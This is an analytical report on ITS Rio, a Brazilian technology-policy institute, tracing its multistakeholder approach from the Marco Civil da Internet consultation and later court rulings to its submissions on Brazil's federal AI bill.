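# ITS Rio's multistakeholder approach to making technology law, from the Marco Civil to artificial intelligence

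## What ITS Rio is and how it says research becomes law

The Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) is a Brazilian non-profit that researches how digital technology affects law and society and tries to influence the rules for that technology. It owes much of its reputation to the Marco Civil da Internet, Law 12.965 of 2014, which sets rights and duties for internet use in Brazil. The Ministry of Justice drafted the law with the help of a public consultation, in which anyone may comment on a proposed rule before the authorities settle it. Several people who later led ITS Rio helped run the consultation, and they have presented it ever since as a good way to make technology law.

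Organisations that want to change policy often write down a "theory of change", an account of how they expect their activities to lead to the results they want. ITS Rio appears never to have published a document with that title, so an outsider has to infer its theory from its statements and conduct. Its founders have written at length about what they think made the Marco Civil work, so there is a fair amount of evidence.

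### People and origins

Ronaldo Lemos, Carlos Affonso Souza and Sérgio Branco, who have all taught law, founded the institute. ITS Rio's *Annual Report 2016* (2017) gives 2013 as the founding year, and by that December the staff were holding public debates at their Rio offices. Fabro Steibel, who studies online participation, and Celina Bottino also appear repeatedly in the institute's work on the Marco Civil. They wrote the chapter on how the law came about in the institute's book about it, Souza, Viola and Lemos's *Brazil's Internet Bill of Rights* (2017).

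The team draws heavily on universities. ITS Rio's mission page, *Keep the Internet Open*, says its researchers come from institutions including the Rio de Janeiro State University (UERJ), the Pontifical Catholic University, Fundação Getulio Vargas and the MIT Media Lab. It also says the institute has special consultative status with the United Nations Economic and Social Council. Souza teaches law at UERJ and, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Carlos Affonso Souza*, sits on the executive committee of a global network of more than 100 internet research centres. Recent publications on ITS Rio's home page include a design for a Brazilian AI safety institute.

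ITS Rio did not exist when the Marco Civil consultation took place in 2009 and 2010. The Ministry's partner was the Centre for Technology and Society, a research unit at Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a private university and think tank. Lemos recalls that in May 2007 he called for a "civil rights framework" for the internet in the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo*, as an alternative to a harsh cybercrime bill then before Congress. In 2008 the Ministry invited the group of FGV professors he led to create an open drafting process. Branco, in the same book, mentions that those professors are now at ITS Rio. Open Society Foundations' *An Online Bill of Rights in Brazil*, a 2014 interview with Lemos, also mentions the move and says the foundations funded both the FGV centre and the new institute.

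So the institute inherited the experience through its people, and it describes their part in fairly measured terms. ITS Rio's *Marco Civil da Internet (Brazilian Civil Rights Framework for the Internet)* credits the directors with leading a team that gave "legal and strategic support" to the consultation. Souza wrote in the Portuguese original of ITS Rio's *Relatório Anual 2016* (2017) that nobody is the author of the Marco Civil, because it came out of many voices, but he counted himself and his colleagues among its *idealizadores*, the people who thought it up. The English version of the report has "founders" instead.

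### From a legal question to a draft

ITS Rio's mission page lists five kinds of work in which the team claims expertise. ITS Rio presents them as skills, but in sequence they describe most of the steps from a new technology to a new law.

Staff at ITS Rio begin by researching an emerging technology to identify the opportunities and problems it brings and the legal questions it raises. They then examine these from economic, social and cultural angles, looking especially for ways the technology could restrict fundamental rights or widen inequality. Once they have a view, they explain it to policy makers, experts, activists and the general public. They then move on to political work, which ITS Rio describes as mobilising "progressive forces to capture value or oppose threats" and designing "collaborations between competing interests for the public good". Throughout, the institute partners with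 universities, civil society groups, companies and government agencies, and offers them independent expertise.

The implied reasoning is that research gives the institute something useful to tell officials, explaining that research builds an audience for it, and partnerships give access to the people who decide. A text that rival interests have already worked on together should be easier to pass than one that surprises them.

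ITS Rio mobilises progressive forces, which means taking a side, but it also designs collaborations between competing interests, which depend on the other sides trusting it. These two roles are in tension. It took a side in June 2015, when Anatel, the telecommunications regulator, was considering whether to block mobile phones that it had not approved. ITS Rio and the digital-rights group Access Now filed a technical opinion against the idea. They argued that checking every handset's identification number would create a huge database that the authorities could use for mass surveillance, and that the block would reduce internet access for people on low incomes. The opinion drew some publicity, and Anatel replied formally that it was still studying the matter and would inform users before it acted.

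Its work on two federal privacy consultations that year was closer to brokering. One concerned the decree that would put the Marco Civil into effect, and the other concerned a draft law on personal data. In an interview with the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), ITS Rio said it had mapped the other groups' submissions, turned policy briefings into graphics, and met with both officials and companies. The meetings with officials helped the staff understand the political implications of changes between versions of a text. The meetings with companies were more difficult, but the institute considered them very important because negotiations with government need some common ground.

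None of the five kinds of work covers what happens after a draft reaches the legislature, where members can rewrite or shelve it. This is a large gap in a theory about making law, and Lemos has partly filled it.

### Why bring everyone in

ITS Rio favours a collaborative way of making rules called a multistakeholder process. Government, companies, civil society and academics all take part, and each states its position openly. Lemos defines it as a process that strengthens democracy by giving people more opportunity to take part in decisions that directly affect them.

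The founders also argue that it produces better law, but for different reasons. Branco writes that members of Congress usually know little about technology and that people who do know about it are often outside democratic decision-making, so it made sense to use the internet to gather expertise from anyone willing to offer it. Lemos puts more weight on bargaining. In the Marco Civil consultation, each group commented in public and could read what the others had written. He thinks this made compromise easier by reducing the advantage any party could gain from information the others lacked. A well-chosen panel of experts might therefore satisfy Branco's argument but not Lemos's, which requires the opposing interests themselves to take part and state their positions openly.

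### What an online consultation needs

Steibel, Eduardo Alonso and Federico Beltramelli examined the conditions for success in a chapter of Girard and Acosta y Lara's *Impact 2.0* (2012), a collection on how research reaches policy makers in Latin America. They compared the Marco Civil consultation with a Uruguayan one on digital television. From the Brazilian case they drew four conditions for starting an online consultation.

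The first is a government body with a real interest in public participation. Such a body can turn comments into an official draft, and people are more likely to contribute if they believe officials will listen. In Uruguay, the ministry that had proposed the online hearing declined to convene it, ran a separate formal procedure, and then excluded the online results. Independent academics and a non-profit foundation had helped set up the hearing, but even these capable partners could not make up for the ministry's lack of involvement.

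A consultation also needs an active online community that cares about the subject, or few people will comment. Brazil already had one because activists had organised online against the cybercrime bill. Bruce Girard, one of the book's editors, points out that this made the Marco Civil an unusually favourable case, because internet governance mattered to people who were practised at debating online. Consultation would be harder for a law that mainly concerns people who rarely debate online.

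A research institution or think tank, such as ITS Rio, must also be willing to lend its expertise and influence. In the two countries, researchers designed the consultations, helped to choose the technology, moderated discussion, set out the issues and options, and brought in civil society groups. A ministry has the authority to propose a law but may lack the technical knowledge or contacts for this work, while activists may have both but lack the authority. A research institution can work with ministries and activists, and can put a complaint about a draft into words that a government lawyer can use.

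The last requirement is a platform that keeps the discussion between officials and citizens coherent. On the Marco Civil site, for example, people could comment on individual paragraphs of the text, which helps drafters far more than a page of general opinions.

Alonso, Beltramelli and Steibel themselves call these conditions speculative. They derived them from one successful case and from interviews with the officials, academics and web designers who had planned and run it, including Souza. Steibel had joined ITS Rio by the time of the 2016 annual report.

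He also changed the condition about think tanks almost at once. In *Consultas públicas online e o marco digital no processo legislativo brasileiro*, Steibel (2012) replaced the research institution with "technical expertise" for turning online contributions into legislative documents. A ministry with good lawyers could meet that requirement without outside help, so a think tank becomes a convenient source of expertise and the case for needing one is weaker. As far as Steibel could tell, the four conditions were necessary for a consultation to begin, but he left open whether they were sufficient.

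ITS Rio later tried something similar with less government backing. In 2015 it launched MUDAMOS, a website where anyone could register and debate public policy in successive rounds. After each round, the staff and a specialist partner were to turn the comments into recommendations and deliver them to the relevant officials. Government representatives sat on the project's transparency committee with academics and civil society groups, but ITS Rio ran the debates itself. The first year's debates covered political reform and public safety. ITS Rio reported more than 2,500 registrations and a large Facebook audience that year, without pointing to any law or policy that had changed as a result. One year is a short trial, but the outcome fits the argument that a consultation depends on a public body committed to using its results.

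### Lemos's caveat

In his chapter for Souza and colleagues, Lemos calls "multistakeholderism" at present "more of a mantra than anything else". He considers it a helpful and important place to start, but says it cannot by itself resolve the disputes that a law like the Marco Civil provokes. Somebody then has to build bridges between the groups, avoid polarisation and be ready to compromise. His view fits the Marco Civil's history, since by Branco's count the final vote on the bill was postponed more than 20 times. Souza also spoke of "building bridges and connecting different perspectives" when ITS Rio joined the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies and non-profit groups.

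This theory is more demanding than the list on the mission page. If bargaining settles the outcome, a consultation mainly prepares for the bargaining by showing each side what the others want and how strongly. Comments alone will not get a bill passed, so the institute also needs credible independence and people whom companies, activists and officials will all accept as go-betweens because of it.

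### Money and independence

*ITS's Guidelines and Independence* (2017) sets out ITS Rio's rules on independence. No funder may provide more than 20% of the institute's overall budget. This cap does not limit the combined share of any one industry, although the guidelines do require money from several kinds of stakeholder. No supporter may interfere in a project's conduct or results. Board members receive no pay, a second independent board oversees the finances, and an outside firm audits the accounts every year. A growing share of income comes from the institute's own courses. ITS Rio is a non-profit association with 501(c)(3) charity status in the United States, which brings further requirements.

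Google Brazil, Facebook and the online marketplace Mercado Livre are among the forty organisations listed at the end of ITS Rio's 2016 annual report. The list also includes the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations, the Lemann Foundation and the World Bank. Its heading is "Sponsors and partners" in the English edition and "Financiadores e parceiros" (funders and partners) in the Portuguese edition. The list gives no sums and does not separate funders from partners, so it does not show whether or how much any of the companies paid.

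Two of the founders also hold positions outside the institute. The World Economic Forum's profile *Ronaldo Lemos* describes him as a partner in a law firm that specialises in technology and a member of the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Facebook's content decisions. RioMarket's *Carlos Affonso Souza* lists Souza as a partner in another law firm.

Exact figures are available for only one foundation, Luminate. Its *Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro (ITS) 2017 Grant* and the entries beside it record $575,000 over two years from 2017, as general funding with an emphasis on data work, and $900,000 over three years from 2019 for work on democracy, disinformation and the accountability of algorithms. Luminate gave a further $80,000 in 2021. Spread evenly, the 2019 grant comes to $300,000 a year, which would be within the 20% cap only if ITS Rio's annual budget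 was at least $1.5 million.

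## The Marco Civil consultation and what Congress did with it

### A cybercrime bill and an alternative to it

The Marco Civil began as a response to a cybercrime bill that had been in Congress since 1999. By 2007 it was known as the Azeredo bill, after Eduardo Azeredo, a senator who had amended it. Souza, Steibel and Lemos (2017), in *Notes on the creation and impacts of Brazil’s Internet Bill of Rights*, recount that the bill would have set prison terms of up to four years for "jailbreaking" a mobile phone (removing the maker's restrictions) or copying songs from a CD to another device. Academics objected first. Activists followed with an online petition that soon had 150,000 signatures, and they nicknamed the bill "Digital AI-5" after a decree the military dictatorship had used to restrict fundamental rights.

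The bill's opponents had no agreed alternative until Lemos proposed a civil framework in a 2007 newspaper article. Bottino and Steibel, in the book by Souza and colleagues, think the name "Marco Civil" helped because it attracted people who wanted to promote rights as well as people who only wanted to stop the bill. They write that by May 2009 it was clear that opposition alone would fail.

The following month President Lula told a free software forum in Porto Alegre that Brazil did not need a criminal law for the internet and would do better to amend its Civil Code. Lemos dates the Ministry of Justice's invitation to the organisers to 2008, but the article he wrote with Souza and Steibel places it after Lula's speech. In both accounts, Lula had backed the idea before anyone posted a comment, so the consultation did not have to persuade the government.

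### Two rounds of comments

The organisers adapted Digital Culture, a Ministry of Culture website. Anyone could read the proposals and comments, but people had to register to comment.

The first round ran from 29 October to 17 December 2009 and dealt with principles rather than legal wording. Topics included privacy, freedom of expression, intermediary liability (when an online service is legally responsible for what its users post) and net neutrality (the rule that network operators must treat all data alike). Participants could support a principle, reword it or propose another. The organisers drew on ten principles that the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, CGI.br, had approved that year.

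Staff at the Ministry's Secretariat of Legislative Affairs and the outside experts then read every contribution, picked out the main trends and wrote a draft bill around them. The site had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but the team did not count the votes. It had stopped trusting the scores after noticing that early comments collected more votes simply because they had been there longer. A small group of officials and academics therefore used their own judgement to decide what counted as a trend.

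The second round opened on 8 April 2010. People could now comment on the draft article by article, agree or disagree with the wording, propose their own and answer each other. The team also went to conferences and workshops to recruit participants. Many of the organisers had thought 30 days would be enough for useful comments, but the longer and more formal submissions came just before the deadline. The organisers extended the round by a week, to 30 May. The late submissions are a problem for Lemos's view that open positions make compromise easier, because a group that files in the last few days gives the others little time to reply.

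Published counts of the comments differ. Souza and colleagues give over 800 for the first round and about 1,200 for the second, or roughly 2,000 altogether. Bottino and Steibel give over 1,500 comments from 275 authors. One academic team counted 686 comments in the first round and took the government's figure of 1,141 for the second, while another analysed 2,095. None of them explains the differences. On any of these counts, at most a few hundred people took part, in a country of nearly 200 million.

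### How objections changed the liability rule

Brazil had a recent example of what could go wrong without a clear rule on liability. In 2006 someone filmed the model Daniella Cicarelli and her boyfriend in an intimate moment on a Spanish beach, and the video spread online. She sued Google. Users kept re-uploading the video after each removal, so a judge ordered all of YouTube blocked in Brazil, then reversed the order two days later after a public outcry. Branco counts the case among the main events that led to the Marco Civil.

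The draft the Ministry published in April 2010 followed American copyright law. Under Article 20, a service would be liable for a user's post if the service did not remove it within a reasonable time after the offended person sent a notice. The service would also have to give the user a way to contest the notice.

Bragatto, Sampaio and Nicolás (2015), in *A segunda fase da consulta do marco civil da internet*, found 85 messages against this article. Its defenders argued that courts were too slow and costly to handle every complaint. Some preferred a Canadian-style system, which also did without a judge but gave the user a better chance to respond. Opponents argued that a private company had no authority to decide what people may say. They also feared that large corporations would benefit, since an ordinary person threatened with legal action would probably take down even useful information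 to avoid an expensive dispute. Newspaper opinion pieces made similar criticisms.

The Ministry rewrote the article while the round was still open. Under the new wording, a service would be liable only if it ignored a court order to remove the content. The rule became Article 19 of the law. Article 21 makes an exception for sexual images published without consent, for which a notice from the person shown is enough. Branco explains the exception by saying that waiting for an overloaded court would be unfair to the victim.

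This is the best evidence that comments could change the text. The commenters moved the Ministry away from its own proposal and from the practice of the courts, which had usually held services liable if they ignored a private notice.

### What the Supreme Court did to the rule

Article 19 stayed in that form for eleven years. Two appeals then brought it before the Supreme Court (STF). In one, described in the STF's *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*, a teacher had sued over an online community, and the lower court ordered the platform to delete it and pay compensation. The platform argued that it owed nothing because it had deleted the community when the court told it to. On 26 June 2025 the STF ruled, by eight votes to three, that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional because it gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy.

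The platforms asked for clarification, and on 17 June 2026 the judges unanimously settled the final wording. Richter (2026), in *STF confirma regras para responsabilizar big techs por conteúdo ilegal*, reports that services now share liability for damage from users' criminal or unlawful content, unless they can show reasonable doubt about whether it was unlawful. After a private notice they must remove several kinds of content, including:

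- attacks on democracy and terrorism;
- encouragement of suicide or self-harm;
- incitement to discrimination and hatred of women;
- child pornography and human trafficking.

The court-order rule still covers some services, such as e-mail and closed online meetings (Coutinho, *STF dá 60 dias para plataformas se adequarem às novas regras*, 2026). The new liability rules apply from 27 June 2025 (NovoEste, *STF dá 60 dias para big techs cumprirem regras definidas pela Corte*, 2026). For the wider duties, such as keeping a legal representative in Brazil, the Court allowed 60 days from the publication of the judgment's minutes (Jornal de Brasília, *STF tem maioria por prazo de 60 dias para big techs*, 2026). No further appeal is possible.

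For a list of serious content, the judges have restored something close to the private-notice rule that commenters persuaded the Ministry to drop in 2010. The old objection to that rule still applies. The free-expression group ARTIGO 19 (2025) points out that the court-order rule rested on the prediction that services will remove lawful posts to be safe if they risk liability without a judge's decision. Judges and officials present the new regime as provisional. The National Council of Justice, CNJ (2025), insists in a booklet that the Court "did not legislate" and that its criteria will hold only until Congress acts. Congress could therefore still bring back the 2010 solution or write another, within the limits of the Constitution.

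### Delay inside the government

The government did not send the bill to Congress until 24 August 2011, more than a year after the second round closed. Souza and colleagues attribute the delay first to the change of president, from Lula to Dilma Rousseff, and then to new ministers who wanted a different direction from their predecessors. They admit that after the long consultation the decision on a final text was "again in the hands of government ministers", and they take the delay as a sign of how fragile public participation was.

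In a footnote they quote a harsher verdict from Daniel O'Maley, who studied Brazil's internet freedom activists. O'Maley accepted that the consultation gave a small number of activists a new way to take part, but found that it "did not fundamentally alter the decision-making power structure of government".

The rule on connection logs, the records of when a user goes online and from which address, supports O'Maley. The draft would have required internet providers to keep these logs for up to six months. Bragatto and colleagues counted 47 messages against this provision, many of them opposed to any compulsory retention because of its cost or the threat to privacy. The government still sent Congress a bill that required providers to keep the logs for a year. Commenters got what they wanted on liability but not on logs. The Ministry and the cabinet made both decisions, which commenters could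 influence but had no means of controlling.

### Three years in Congress

Alessandro Molon, of the governing Workers' Party, was the bill's rapporteur in the Chamber of Deputies, responsible for reporting on it and proposing changes. In 2012 the legislature held its own online consultation, along with public hearings and regional seminars. The bill still made little progress, mainly because of disputes over net neutrality and copyright.

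The bill's prospects changed in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed American surveillance programmes, some of them aimed at Brazil. Rousseff's government needed a quick response and chose the Marco Civil, although Souza and colleagues concede that little of its wording concerned spying. On 11 September the government put the bill under constitutional urgency, which blocked other votes until the deputies had dealt with it.

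The government also tried to make the bill fit its new purpose. It proposed requiring foreign companies to store Brazilian users' data in Brazil, but dropped the idea after critics warned that it would fragment the internet. Officials also moved several privacy provisions into the Marco Civil from a draft data protection law, which had been through its own consultation. These provisions stayed in the bill, but in their hurry officials left out some of the related text. For example, they included the requirement of express consent for collecting personal data without the exceptions in the original draft.

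Two bargains then cleared the way for a vote. Copyright holders disliked the court-order rule, so the negotiators added a paragraph that exempted copyright until a separate law covered it. Parts of the private sector disliked net neutrality, so the negotiators added a line, now in Article 3, that protects the freedom to adopt business models online as long as they respect the law's other principles. Since net neutrality is one of those principles, the wording conceded little. Article 9 left a more important opening because it let a presidential decree set the details of the permitted exceptions to net neutrality. Rousseff did not issue the decree until May 2016, in her last days in office before her impeachment trial.

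The Chamber passed the bill on 25 March 2014. Senators proposed more than 40 amendments, but the Senate accepted no major ones and approved the bill on 22 April. Rousseff signed it the next day at NETmundial, an international conference on internet governance in São Paulo. The Senate's haste suited Rousseff, who wanted to show the law to foreign delegations, and the conference created a deadline that no online consultation could have.

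### Who won and who lost

Lemos drew up a table of the main groups' positions for the book by Souza and colleagues. He calls it a "rough and simplistic sketch", but it is the clearest first-hand record of the bargaining. A "safe harbour" here means protection from liability for what users post.

| Issue | Telecoms companies | Civil society | Global internet companies | Brazilian internet companies | Broadcasters | Government | Police and lawyers | Result |
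|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality | Against | For | Neutral | For | For | For | Neutral | Passed |
| Much stronger privacy | Against | For | Against | Against | For | Neutral | Against | Partly passed |
| Safe harbour for speech | Neutral | For | For | For | For | Neutral | Against | Passed |
| Data retention | Neutral | Against | Neutral | Against | Neutral | For | For | Passed |
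| Data storage in Brazil | Neutral | Against | Against | Against | Neutral | For | For | Not passed |
| Safe harbour for copyright | Neutral | For | For | Against | Against | Neutral | Against | Not passed |
| Express removal of revenge porn | Neutral | Against | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | For | For | Passed |

Civil society won outright on three of the seven issues, lost on three and got part of what it wanted on privacy. The government and the police supported data retention, which passed against civil society's wishes. The defeat could have been worse. Lemos points out that an earlier proposal would have kept the data for five years, and that retention had previously depended on opaque agreements between police and companies. Broadcasters did not lose outright on any issue. Telecoms companies cared about only two issues and lost on net neutrality, the more contested one.

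The table supports Lemos's claim that the law was a compromise, since most groups can point to a gain and a loss. It gives weaker support to his claim that the process made everyone's position visible, because Bottino and Steibel report different positions on net neutrality in another chapter of the same book. They list global internet companies and law enforcement as opponents, while Lemos lists them as neutral. They also describe Brazilian internet companies and broadcasters as neutral, while Lemos says they were in favour. The groups may have changed their minds between the consultation and the final negotiations, but neither chapter mentions this. Since the organisers disagreed afterwards about where four of the seven groups stood, other participants may also have found it hard to tell.

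### What independent researchers found

The organisers wrote most of the accounts of the consultation's success, so studies by outsiders are a useful check. Bragatto and colleagues analysed 363 comments from the second round, taken from the articles that drew the most discussion. They found a good debate, with fewer than ten rude messages even though nobody actively moderated the site. Almost half of the comments replied to another participant or argument, and about 77% gave reasons. They also found that the bill sent to Congress wholly or partly reflected 49.3% of the comments. This doesn't show how much the comments influenced the bill, because some commenters will have asked for things that the Ministry already intended to do.

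Participation was much narrower, with 15 of the 83 users in the sample writing 63% of the messages. In the first round, 14 users had written about two thirds. Bragatto and colleagues concluded that only a specialised public had taken part, and blamed poor publicity. They also found that a libertarian outlook prevailed. This may help to explain the later history of Article 19, because participants who worried mainly about censorship were likely to give less weight to people harmed by online content, such as the teacher in the Supreme Court case.

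The figures also make it harder to describe the consultation as multistakeholder. Individuals sent 96% of the messages in the sample, while companies, public bodies and civil society organisations together sent 4%. Some of the individuals may have worked for interested organisations, and one long submission from a trade association can matter more than dozens of short comments. Even so, the site looks more like a discussion among well-informed individuals than a place where organised interests bargained in public. Much of the bargaining that settled the law took place later, in Congress.

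In *O Marco Civil da Internet*, Capone, Ituassu and colleagues (2022) examined whether the arguments reached the press and Congress. They identified 322 distinct arguments in 2,095 comments and 4,177 tweets, then searched for them in 575 news items and 175 speeches in Congress. They found 71% of the arguments in the press, 30% in the Chamber and 8% in the Senate, though they had only eight Senate speeches. Legislators also had different priorities from the commenters. Content removal, the most disputed topic in the second round, hardly came up in the Chamber's speeches and did not appear in the Senate's.

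The researchers rightly do not claim that the consultation caused the later debate. One of the arguments that spread most widely was that the United States tracks other people's communications. After Snowden, deputies and journalists would have said so even if nobody had posted it on a government website in 2010. But the team found no press coverage of the Marco Civil from the months before the first round, so the consultation probably helped put the subject on the agenda.

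### The copyright consultation

*Marco Civil vs. Copyright Reform* (Valente, Kira and Ruiz, 2017) compares the Marco Civil consultation with one on copyright law, which the Ministry of Culture held a year after the first began. Both used an online platform to gather comments on a reform, but the copyright bill never reached Congress. The paper found that both projects had struggled with infrastructure, with creating good conditions for discussion and with responding to participants.

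The copyright reform had its own consultation, but the resulting bill never reached Congress. This affected the Marco Civil, whose negotiators had left copyright out partly because they expected the reform to deal with it. Leaving it out helped the Marco Civil through Congress, but without a new copyright law, judges had to work out for themselves when a service was liable for its users' infringements.

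*Os desafios das consultas públicas online* (Barros, 2016) compares the three platforms used while Brazil was making the Marco Civil and concludes that organisers should plan for both experts and lay people, publicise the consultation widely and respond to what participants say. It also recommends that decision-making rules include consultation as a formal step. Brazil had no such rule in 2010, which is why a new cabinet could hold the Marco Civil back for a year and the copyright bill could disappear without a vote.

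## The federal AI bill

### From the Senate to the Chamber

In 2022 the Senate appointed a commission of jurists to draft a general law on artificial intelligence. Rodrigo Pacheco, then the Senate's president, introduced the result as Bill 2338 in May 2023. Senator Eduardo Gomes became its rapporteur, and on 24 April 2024 his office released a text to replace the entire bill. Gomes revised it again before the Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024.

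The bill sorts uses of AI by risk, much as the European Union's AI Act does. It bans a few uses, such as exploiting a vulnerable group to push its members into dangerous behaviour. It attaches heavy duties to a list of high-risk uses and lighter duties to the rest.

A special committee of the Chamber of Deputies held hearings on the bill from May to September 2025 and planned to report that December. The report was still unfinished on 9 June 2026, when the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week and wanted to talk to the Senate first (Brasil 247's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). The bill was still in the Chamber on 1 October, with 37 other proposals attached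 to it (Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). By early December there was no news of a vote, and the bill had spent longer in Congress than the Marco Civil did.

### Separate submissions instead of a shared draft

Both houses gathered opinions mainly through hearings and written submissions. At a hearing, a committee chooses the speakers and the theme, and each speaker addresses the legislators. A technical note, a short expert document with comments and proposed wording, allows more detail, but it goes to the rapporteur's office, and other contributors may never see it.

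In the Marco Civil consultation, by contrast, everyone commented in public on the same draft. Separate notes cannot ease compromise in the way Lemos describes, even if every interested group sends one, because only the rapporteur can compare them.

The Senate's process became less open as it went on. In *100 IA*, a study of AI uses that it completed after September 2024, ITS Rio writes that the jurists heard more than 100 experts in hearings, events and public consultations. The Senate group that took over also received contributions but did not publish them. ITS Rio contrasts this with Europe, where it says the debate stayed open to the end.

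### What the institute asked for on process

ITS Rio sent its *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024) to Gomes's office on 8 May 2024, two weeks after the substitute text came out. The institute complained that the deadline was too short for a full analysis, and it addressed only a few points that were simple or likely to have a large effect.

ITS Rio cited the Marco Civil and Brazil's data protection law as proof that the country knew how to run structured public consultations. It wrote that the AI bill had attracted participation, but with little diversity, and that contributors had received no formal reply explaining which suggestions the senators had accepted and why. The Central Bank gives such replies in its own consultations. ITS Rio asked for a schedule of hearings on the published text, using varied methods, including online tools for public participation.

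The request for replies is the strongest of these. Replying would take little effort, and a rapporteur who has to explain a refusal cannot ignore a well-argued objection. However, the Marco Civil is a weak precedent for replies, because its organisers also struggled to respond to participants. It is little better as a precedent for diversity, because participation was narrow. The note gives no figures for who had taken part in the Senate.

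ITS Rio also had a modest interest of its own, since it had built a participation platform, MUDAMOS, and ended the note by offering to supply the legislature with such tools.

### Competition, risk and innovation

ITS Rio wanted Gomes to rebuild the bill in three parts, on competition, risk control and innovation. It complained that the draft did not address market concentration and barely addressed jobs. Large technology companies were buying or taking control of new AI firms, and the institute feared a repeat of what had happened in other digital markets. It proposed faster procedures for competition authorities and automated monitoring of AI markets. It also wanted Brazil's existing training bodies to retrain workers, and suggested that the law could divide responsibilities among the federal government, states and municipalities.

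The part on risk was the most radical. ITS Rio argued that legislators should not prohibit a use or label it high-risk without evidence of how likely and how serious the harm would be, and it saw no sign that the draft rested on such an assessment. It also found the draft's categories confusing because they mixed a system's features, its field of use and the firm's place in the supply chain. Instead of risk tiers fixed in advance, it recommended that each sector regularly review its uses of AI, grade them on the evidence and set duties to match.

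In *100 IA*, ITS Rio gives British medical software as an example of how this might work. A regulator allows a product to be used under supervision, then decides how risky it is based on what happens. This bases the rule on experience with real products, but some evidence of harm appears only after people have been harmed. The scheme therefore depends on close supervision and on someone paying for the damage, though the note does not say who.

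ITS Rio's argument about innovation is mainly about cost. It cited a European estimate that high-risk uses absorb 4–5% of available investment. A large company can spread that cost over many products, while a start-up may sell itself to a larger rival or never launch. On this view, heavy rules imposed in advance also harm competition.

The institute's main remedy was regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials under adapted rules. Gomes's text said that authorities "may" authorise them. ITS Rio proposed changing "may" to "must", guaranteeing at least one sandbox the money and staff to operate, and giving small firms and start-ups priority access. It took much of this from the European AI Act, although elsewhere in the note it objected to Brazil's copying the Act's risk tiers.

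ITS Rio also borrowed from the Act's treatment of research, but less successfully. Gomes's draft exempted testing, development and research that had not reached the market. ITS Rio called this distinction arbitrary and pointed to a European exemption for systems that serve only scientific research. But the Act also has a separate exemption, similar to the one in Gomes's draft, for research before a product reaches the market, which the note doesn't mention. The institute's replacement wording covers research "placed in circulation on the market" as long as its purpose remains purely scientific. Read literally, this would remove the draft's exemption for unreleased work.

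### What the Senate's text contains

The bill that the Senate passed keeps the risk tiers ITS Rio wanted to replace, so the institute's largest request failed. However, a network of regulators coordinated by the data protection authority can revise the high-risk list, and sector regulators help apply the law. This partly addresses ITS Rio's concern about categories going out of date.

The bill includes sandboxes, but so did the April draft. In 2025, speakers at the Chamber's hearings were still asking for help for small firms, proposing a seal of conformity designed for them and shared computing facilities for start-ups. The research exemption still ends when a product reaches the market.

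The Senate's text has provisions on protecting and training workers, a subject ITS Rio had found almost absent. Free competition is one of the bill's principles, but no part of the bill is devoted to it. The Chamber has since addressed competition in a separate bill that could put Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft under special antitrust rules. It passed that bill in early December 2026 and sent it to the Senate, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026).

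None of these matches shows that the note changed the bill. Trade unions had their own reasons to want protection for workers, and both the senators and ITS Rio were reading the European Act. ITS Rio had asked for a formal reply to contributors, which would have made the institute's influence much easier to trace.

### The "100 IA" study

After criticising the senators for classifying risks without evidence, ITS Rio collected evidence for *100 IA* on how existing Brazilian uses of AI would fare under the bill. The staff compiled 110 uses by consulting different sectors, with help from the industry association ABRIA, and by searching Brazilian periodicals and particular fields such as health and farming. They recorded what each tool did, how it worked, where it was developed and whom it served. They then compared the tools with the 13 high-risk categories in Gomes's version of the bill of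 7 June 2024.

They judged that 38 of the 110 uses, or 35%, were potentially high-risk.

| High-risk category | Matches in the sample |
|---|---|
| Health | 17 |
| Education and training | 5 |
| Administration of justice | 4 |
| Recruitment and management of workers | 3 |
| Investigations by authorities | 3 |
| Access to essential services | 2 |
| Assessment for essential public services | 2 |
| Biometric identification | 2 |
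| Five other categories, including self-driving vehicles and border control | 0 |

ITS Rio compared its 35% figure with 18% in a similar study of European companies and 10% in an official European estimate. It concluded that, if its sample even partly reflected the potential market, the bill would place an exceptional burden on about a third of that market.

According to the study, its sample does not represent the Brazilian market. Health accounted for 42% of the uses, farming for 25% and education for 16%. About a third of uses are high-risk both inside and outside the health sector, so the large number of health tools does not by itself explain the result. The way the staff found the tools matters more, because an industry association and press searches tend to turn up products that firms want to publicize.

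The European figure is also hard to compare with ITS Rio's. The German organisation appliedAI, whose study inspired ITS Rio's, classed 18% of the systems in its sample as high-risk but could not classify another 40%, so the true share could have been as high as 58%. ITS Rio counted every Brazilian use that was potentially high-risk, so its figure may include doubtful cases that appliedAI left unclassified.

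The study is more useful as a test of the bill's wording. One tool in the sample calculates the radiation dose for a cancer patient, and another helps doctors keep up with medical literature. ITS Rio argued that both might count as "assisting" diagnosis or treatment, although the first is plainly more dangerous. But the clause it quotes applies only where there is a relevant risk to someone's physical or mental integrity. That condition probably separates the two tools, though a developer would still have to guess what "relevant" means. The examples from education are harder to classify. For example, the bill treats the assessment and monitoring of students as high-risk, but it is unclear whether that includes software that personalises teaching.

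In May, ITS Rio asked Gomes to abandon advance regulation based on degrees of risk. By the end of the study, it had softened its position and recommended clearer definitions and more flexibility for each sector "without abandoning" risk-based regulation.

### Two other civil society positions

The consumer group Idec has concentrated on what happens after harm occurs. It favours strict and joint liability, under which an injured person would not have to prove fault and could claim the full amount from any company involved. The case for this rule is that someone wrongly refused credit by an automated system cannot inspect the system or tell whether the bank or the developer made the mistake. Brazil's consumer code already largely works this way. The usual objection is that a small developer might have to pay for a customer's misuse of its product.

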